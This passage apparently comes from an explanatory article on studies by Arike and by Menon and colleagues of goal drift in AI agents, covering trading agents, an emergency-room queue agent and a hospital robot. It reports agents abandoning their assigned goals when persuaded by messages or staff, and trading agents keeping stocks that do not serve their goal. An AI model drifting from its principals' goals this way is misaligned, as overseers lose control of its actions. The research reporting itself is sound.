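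Apparent drift can also come from values the model acquired in training. Arike and colleagues found that messages caused the most drift when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the agent managed an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first, while staff urged it to treat the sickest first. An agent that followed the staff's urging would score badly for drift, although many people would prefer what it did.

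For the hospital robot, supplying the missing information was enough to distinguish a stale subgoal from goal displacement. That test is harder to apply to the newer trading agents, which often stated the correct goal but kept stocks that didn't serve it. This looks like goal displacement, though Menon and colleagues found a simpler explanation for GPT-5 mini, which had struggled with the assigned goal. It followed the goal consistently once the prompt said explicitly that the budget included stocks already in the portfolio. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all.
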